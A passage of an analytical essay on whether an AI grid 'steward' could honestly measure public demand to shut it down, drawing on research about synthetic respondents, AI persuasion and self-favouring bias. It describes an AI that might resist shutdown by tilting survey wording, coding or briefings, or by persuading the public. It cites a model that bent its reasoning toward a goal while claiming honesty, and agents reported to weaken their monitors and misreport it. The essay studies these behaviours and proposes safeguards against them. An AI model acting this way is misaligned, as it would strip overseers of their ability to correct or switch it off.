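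Earlier surveys on the same question didn't make the twins more accurate on average. Pew Research Center had asked more than 120 of the questions before, and the average error on these was also 12 points. For a demand to shut down the steward, the AI wouldn't have earlier surveys to use.

Many, but not all, of the misses involved events after the model's training data ended. The body could fix part of this by giving the AI the latest news, including every report about the thirty deaths. But the AI would still have to predict how people would react. The woman whose father depends on a ventilator might have answered a detailed survey last year, when he was healthy. A twin built from her answers would lack the reason for her fear, however much news about the blackout it was given.

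Twins would also distort the indicators. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that when opinion questions offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and twins only 4%, despite instructions that it was realistic not to know things. On one factual question, 98% of twins but only 52% of people correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. Twins could therefore make a public with many non-attitudes and little knowledge look decided and well informed.

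Stable answers over time would mean even less. Two waves of twins gave Trump the same approval rating because the model's information about the country hadn't changed. If the body asked the twins about the steward in January and again in May, identical answers would be no evidence that real people still wanted a shutdown.

### Predicting what people would think after deliberation

To predict the result of a deliberative poll, an AI has to estimate what people think now and how they would respond to arguments they haven't heard. Umbelino and Veri tested a related ability with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how closely people's choices fit their reasons. They gave the survey behind the index to 54 AI models and compared the models' answers with the answers 526 people gave after deliberating, in 24 cases on 19 topics.

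According to Flechtner, the models scored 0.18 on average and people scored 0.34. People did better in 19 of the 24 cases. The models varied considerably, though, and 31 of the 54 did about as well as people overall. Newer models and models designed to reason at length weren't consistently better. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) summarise a newer chapter by Veri and colleagues, which also considers whether models weigh trade-offs and anticipate objections as people do.

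These scores measure how well a model's own choices fit its reasons, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it can forecast people's judgments. An atheist, for example, may be able to predict how a congregation will vote without reasoning as its members do. But an AI that simulates the deliberation and reports the result does need its simulated citizens to respond to arguments as real citizens would.

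Flechtner's groups of five AI models didn't respond like people. For the last column below, Flechtner made the models more diverse by giving them value profiles based on real citizens' survey answers. A positive number means the score or the level of agreement rose.

| | Citizens' assemblies | AI models | AI models with citizens' profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 | 27.7 |
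| Change in DRI | +0.10 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.08 | Not reported | +0.07 |
| Change in agreement on policies | +0.10 | Not reported | −0.01 |

Without profiles, the models' initial views were about a third as diverse as those of real people. During discussion, the models' views moved slightly further apart, while people's moved closer together. The models' scores improved most on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala.

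Giving the models profiles made them more varied than people, but they still didn't deliberate like people. They came to agree more on the considerations but no more on the policies. Flechtner interprets this as the models changing their reasons to fit their choices, as Nina did in the second version of the earlier example. The test with profiles included only 60 discussions on three topics, and the fall in DRI could be due to chance, so the result is more a warning than a firm finding.

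### Why nobody could check the forecast

A pollster can check a prediction of an ordinary survey's results by running the survey. The body could check a prediction of what the public would think after deliberating only by bringing people together to deliberate, and it would then no longer need the prediction.

Another option is to rely on the AI's record in earlier deliberative polls. But it may have learned their published results during training, so the fair test would be to seal its forecasts before new polls begin. Its average error would also need to be compared with how far deliberation moved opinion. If its forecasts for 30 polls were wrong by five points on average, and opinion moved by only six points on average, someone who always predicted no change would have done nearly as well.

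Even an AI that easily beat that standard would have been tested on issues such as taxes and voting rules. Nobody would know whether it would be as accurate in a country in shock after thirty deaths. If the body rejected a demand because the AI predicted that support would fall to 45%, the deliberation would never take place, so a wrong forecast would go undetected and wouldn't count against the AI's record.

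*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how conversations with AI models change people's views to how views changed in four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The changes tended to go in the same direction, which suggests that a conversation with a chatbot could give real people some of the benefits of a deliberative poll at much lower cost. But in Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the researchers say that they need a continual supply of new deliberative polls for comparison, so AI can't replace the polls they use to test it.

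### AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Another option is to ask real people what they think and have AI agents argue for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried this with 746 Americans in a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Each participant divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways:

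- They joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people.
- An agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
- A single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining in themselves, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. None of the three methods included a discussion among several real people, so the study can't show whether the agents reached the same decision people would have.

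In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its simulated person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - q_i|$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the percentage the person wanted for priority i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave every priority 25, the similarity would be 80.

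Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on four other models. None of these advantages depends on how many people hold a view or how carefully they have considered it. If agents debated the steward's future, a campaign could gain influence by telling its supporters to instruct their agents to write more and cooperate less.

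The agents could also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to budget experiments to create conflict. An override debate would have plenty of conflict, and a method that quickly found wording everyone could accept might hide it.

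People also have less reason to reconsider their views when an agent represents them. Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points when they took part themselves and 13.9 points when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, and ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of both figures. But if the agents reach a considered position that the people they represent never adopt, the body has measured the agents' judgment rather than the public's.

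### Using AI to hear from more real people

The strongest argument for using AI to measure public judgment is that far more people could take part. Enríquez and colleagues point out that even well-funded deliberative polls usually reach only a few hundred people, because venues, moderators and travel are expensive. AI can prompt people to reflect, translate what they write, group similar arguments and moderate thousands of discussions at once, at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support people's judgment rather than replace it.

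In one of the Meta polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, software rather than people moderated more than 2,000 small groups in 19 languages across 32 countries. A certifying body could use similar tools to interview everyone in their own language, including people a national poll would normally miss.

Synthetic respondents save less time than one might expect. In Pew's test, the twins took four or five days to complete surveys that real people had answered in about a week. Pew included only 6,700 of the 8,512 people from the January survey because of cost. Faster or cheaper models would help, but AI can speed up surveys of real people too.

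After the blackout, an AI could telephone 50,000 people in a few days, ask each several differently worded questions about the steward, and record their reasons. It could call the same people again in February and May. The body needs these repeated and varied questions to detect non-attitudes. Human pollsters could do the same work, but few countries would pay for it.

The interviewer could still affect the answers. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can make it hard to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it. An AI that asks a follow-up question such as "Did you know that the steward saved the rest of the grid?" has started to persuade the respondent. In South Korea's 2026 surveys on new reactors, automated calls and human interviewers produced results almost eight points apart, even though the automated calls involved no conversation. The body should therefore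 give the AI a fixed list of follow-up questions and assign a random part of the sample to human interviewers.

Some people would also be hard to reach, especially in the district where the power went out and phones ran out of charge. The body would do better to send human interviewers to knock on doors than to fill the gaps with synthetic respondents, which would simulate the people the accident affected most using profiles from before it happened.

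## Whether an AI can measure a demand to override itself

An AI with no stake in the result could help the certifying body telephone people and read their answers, but the steward has a stake because it keeps running if the demand fails. Courts have long held that no one should judge their own cause. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, because he owned shares in the canal company whose case he had heard, even though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

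The rule has exceptions. Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* that American judges may hear a case if virtually every other available judge would have the same interest in it. They have ruled on their own pay for this reason. Everyone in the country depends on the grid, so no pollster is entirely disinterested either. But human pollsters can do the job and don't face being switched off, so necessity doesn't excuse using the steward.

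Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) calls the rule that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth", because public law often lets institutions judge their own powers. The US Congress, for example, settles disputes over its members' elections. Voters can punish a Congress that does this unfairly, but a steward that wrongly rejected an override demand would have blocked the public's way of punishing it.

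### Whether AI models favour themselves

The steward could be biased towards itself or its maker even if it does not fear shutdown as a person fears death. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this.

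The effects were small. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 means entirely favourable answers about a model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the others. Finke and Casper note that nobody could detect such a bias in ordinary conversations; detecting it took a large statistical test. A country would have only one or two findings from its steward, far too few for such a test.

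An experiment on grading comes closer to the certifying body's work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to score answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as an older Anthropic model's than to those labelled as an OpenAI model's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

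Removing the labels would also have worked, but the steward can't do that. If it grades a speech in favour of shutting it down, it can tell from the speech itself which side the speaker is on.

### How to tilt a result without saying anything false

Whoever measures a demand makes at least six choices that could affect the result. Each could favour the steward without a single false statement.

| Choice | Example of a tilt towards the steward |
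|---|---|
| Wording | Ask whether to "switch off the system that prevents blackouts" |
| Timing | Hold the survey just after the steward has handled a storm well |
| Briefing materials | Put the homes that kept their power on page one and the deaths on page six |
| Facilitation | Ask people who want a shutdown for evidence more often than people who don't |
| Coding | Record "turn it off until someone explains this" as undecided |
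| Pass mark | Choose 65% after seeing that support is about 62% |

Small tilts can add up. Suppose 66% of people would want a shutdown after a fair process, and the rule requires 60%. If each of the first five choices lowers measured support by 1.5 points, support falls to 58.5% and the demand fails. Each tilt alone would be too small to notice in a survey of 1,000 people, because the margin of error is about 3 points.

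In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how AI models tilt briefings. They gave 12 versions of AI models three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. They then asked again, adding that an institution wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The models rarely left out facts in either case. But when told the institution's goal, they put the favourable fact ahead of the unfavourable one in 4 to 17 more of every 100 pairs, depending on the model, and described the facts in more flattering language. A fact-checker would not catch a phrase like "just $8,900" for a cost, because the figure is correct.

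Another experiment suggests that misleading people with true statements alone is rare. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models and people tried to persuade others to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. The persuaders used misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But the paper notes that misleading statements are especially hard to identify, so the researchers may have missed some. A steward would also have more reason to avoid false statements if it knew that people would check them.

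Coding text gives analysts even more freedom. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 AI models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. When there was no real effect, choosing a convenient model and prompt could produce a statistically significant one in 94% of cases. When there was a real effect, a different choice could hide it in 98% of cases and reverse its direction in 68%. Outsiders could hardly tell such an analysis from an honest one.

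Honest researchers who made reasonable choices also reached a false conclusion about 31% of the time, even with the best models, and close to 70% of the time when the result was near the threshold for statistical significance. Similarly, coding choices would matter most for a demand close to the pass mark.

Knowing that a demand needs 60% to pass may itself bias a steward's measurement of it. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on the world's giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, a good donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while stating in its reasoning that the estimate was honest.

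### The circularity

The steward's measurement of public demand to override it is least useful when people distrust the steward, which is also when they most need the measurement. People who doubt the steward enough to want an override have reason to doubt its measurements too, and those who trust it enough to let it measure their demand have less need for an override.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a demand is considered, and a probability t that the steward is trustworthy. A trustworthy steward judges demands correctly 90% of the time, while an untrustworthy one rejects every demand. If the steward rejects this demand, the chance that it was considered after all is

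$$\Pr(\text{considered} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{1 - 0.9\,t}{2 - t}$$

| Chance that the steward is trustworthy | Chance that a rejected demand is considered | Chance that a certified demand is considered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 48% | 90% |

In the last row, a rejection barely changes the original 50%. But a certificate is equally convincing in every row, because in this model only a trustworthy steward issues one. A certificate is like a confession, which people believe because it harms the person who makes it. A country could therefore let the steward certify demands to override it but give no weight to the steward's rejections. This would work less well if an untrustworthy steward certified a few minor demands to build a reputation for fairness.

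The demand also affects t. If 70% of the public want a shutdown because they have good grounds to suspect the steward of hiding something, the steward is less likely to be trustworthy than it seemed before the accident. Using last year's estimate of t to dismiss the demand would assume that the public is wrong.

The circularity argument does not cover every case, because a steward can be honest and still run a grid badly. A faulty sensor could make it dangerous to hospitals without making it any worse at counting answers. People may also want humans in charge even if they think the steward is honest and competent, and an honest steward could measure that demand accurately. The argument is strongest when people doubt the steward's honesty or its goals. After an unexplained blackout, though, they may not know whether the cause was a bad sensor or a bad goal.

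### Whether a well-aligned AI escapes the problem

A well-aligned steward, one whose goals match the public's, would want to report the truth, but this resolves the circularity only if the public knows that the steward is well aligned. A badly aligned steward that wanted to survive could publish the same figures with the same explanation, so the public can't tell from the figures which kind it has. A steward's past behaviour is some evidence, but it could behave well for years while nobody was trying to switch it off. In 2026, developers reported cases in which AI agents weakened the systems monitoring them or gave false accounts of having done so.

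Good values can also bias a measurement. In the giraffe experiment, the models' estimates shifted in favour of the good cause. A steward that expects a shutdown to kill patients has a much stronger moral reason than those models had to find that the demand is a panic. It might interpret ambiguous answers as signs of panic without intending to deceive, and its written reasoning might not reveal this. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small and that they didn't test high-stakes decisions.

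A well-aligned steward could ask someone else to measure the demand to override it, since it would know that the public couldn't verify its work. Insisting on measuring the demand itself would be a reason for suspicion. Stepping aside wouldn't prove much, because a badly aligned steward might do the same if it expected the result to favor it anyway, perhaps because it had already changed people's minds.

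### How far an AI can move opinion

The steward may talk to the public every day. For example, someone whose lights go out might ask the power company's chatbot what happened, and the steward might write the answer. After a million such conversations, even a perfectly run survey could record opinions that the steward had helped to form.

*DeliberationBench* used deliberative polls as the standard for judging whether chatbots change people's views for better or worse. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, which together covered 65 proposals, and a control group discussed travel. The conversations averaged about ten minutes.

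People's average shifts correlated with those in the polls only when people had discussed the policies, so the correlation seems to come from the discussions, not just from using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects.

The spread of people's answers, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations but had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise wasn't significantly different from the change in the control group, so the conversations may not have caused it. The polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear.

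They also warn developers against training models to do well on the benchmark. In their article for Cosmos Institute, they explain that chatbots might move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by using faulty arguments or telling only one side of the story. They don't aim for a perfect correlation, because a second random sample might have reached somewhat different conclusions after deliberating, and a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. But they consider a correlation of zero or below a cause for concern. They note other limits: the polls' briefings can't be free of bias, all the participants were American, and old polls go out of date.

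A steward could score well on such a benchmark and still mislead people about itself. If it influenced people fairly on 64 proposals and unfairly on the one about shutting it down, the overall correlation would hardly change, so the body would have to look at the shutdown question separately. *DeliberationBench* singles out differences that materially benefit a model's maker as especially concerning.

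The models in that study weren't trying to persuade anyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to persuade a total of 76,977 British adults in conversations about 707 political issues. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

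Models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. Requiring the steward to tell the truth would therefore make its statements more accurate, but not necessarily less persuasive.

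*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the fact-heavy strategy helped some models but made OpenAI's less persuasive. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was about 14 points. If half the country had conversations that reduced their support for shutting down the steward by 14 points, national support would fall by about 7 points.

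Opponents of the steward might struggle to answer it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from making more claims, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

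Among people whom the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A second vote six months after the first would therefore be less affected by a single round of persuasion, but only if the steward didn't keep talking to people in the meantime.

### What each safeguard would catch

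A country could use several safeguards against a tilted measurement, and each has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys run by people | Wording, facilitation and coding that favour the steward | The pollsters' own biases |
| Methods fixed in advance | Changes to the questions, date or pass mark once results start to come in | A method that was unfair from the start |
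| Rival measuring teams | Wording, briefings or coding that only one side would choose | Mistakes that both teams make, such as trusting the steward's logs |
| Open data | Errors in coding and arithmetic | Questions that nobody asked and people whom nobody reached |
| Random audits | Answers that an AI recorded wrongly | Very small tilts, and accurate records of answers to leading questions |
| AI limited to clerical work | An AI's influence over wording, grading and the pass mark | Tilts in translation, or in the order in which it calls people |

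Having people run the survey gives the steward the fewest opportunities to tilt the result, and it is affordable because a sample of 1,000 is enough. People can also code a modest number of answers. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 labels from people produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without correcting for errors. Statistical corrections reduced false positives but caused researchers to miss many more real effects.

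The body should settle its methods before any accident. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of AI model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. Fixing the survey date in advance is less helpful, because the steward could run the grid with unusual care that week. The body could instead set a two-month period and choose a date within it at random.

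Each side of the dispute could appoint one of the rival teams, and the rule should specify what happens if their results differ. If one team finds 63% support and the other 57%, a third team could repeat the survey. Teams that use AI for coding should use different models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that two models made opposite kinds of error when labelling hate speech, and recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt. Models from different makers could still share a bias towards AI in general, so at least one team should not use AI.

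Random audits need to be larger than one might expect. Suppose an AI and a human coder disagree about a share m of interviews, mostly for innocent reasons, and the AI's errors reduce support for a shutdown by b overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, auditors need to recheck roughly

$$n \approx m\left(\frac{2.8}{b}\right)^2$$

interviews. If the two coders disagree about 10% of interviews, detecting a tilt of 5 points takes about 310 checks, but detecting one of 2 points takes about 1,960. Auditors should draw the sample after the AI has finished coding, so that it can't take more care over the interviews they will check.

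Participants could do some of this checking themselves. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI system that writes statements of a group's common ground. They note that one statement meant to represent 1,000 people is hard to check, and propose dividing the people into tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and combining the statements in stages so that people can inspect each one. Similarly, the body could send each participant a record of their own answer and ask whether it is right.

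Tessler and colleagues also report an unintended bias. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the revisions it wrote after people criticised the drafts gave minority views too much weight. In a country split 70 to 30, the same fault would help the 30 percent who support the steward. People who checked only their own answers wouldn't notice it.

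### Opinion formed before the survey

None of the six safeguards would detect that the steward had changed people's minds before the survey began. Rival teams would find the same 55% support for a shutdown, the open data would confirm it, and auditors would find every answer correctly recorded.

The body could measure some of this influence with an experiment. From the day the steward goes into service, the power company could keep a random tenth of its customers from any contact with the steward and send them information written by people instead. If 70% of these customers wanted a shutdown after the blackout, compared with 62% of everyone else, the steward's messages would probably have reduced support by about 8 points. The true effect could be larger, because people in the two groups would talk to each other.

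Warnings can also help protect people against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that chatbots can be one-sided and may have been instructed to persuade. One version also said which side the chatbot would take. The steward's messages could include a similar warning whenever they mention the steward's own performance, though this might also make people distrust accurate safety information.

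A stricter rule would stop the steward from discussing its own future with the public at all, and let the operator's staff argue its case under their own names. The steward would have to answer factual questions during a blackout, and the order in which it presented the facts could still influence people. If the country paused the steward between two votes, its earlier persuasion would have time to fade, provided the operator didn't use another AI to continue the campaign.

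The steward's longest-lasting influence might come from people getting used to it, rather than from its messages. People who have lived with the steward for 20 years may be unable to imagine a grid without it, and their children will never have seen one. The customers who received no messages would have lived with the same grid, so comparing them with everyone else wouldn't reveal that influence. A neighbouring country without a steward might offer a rough comparison, but its people would differ in many other ways.
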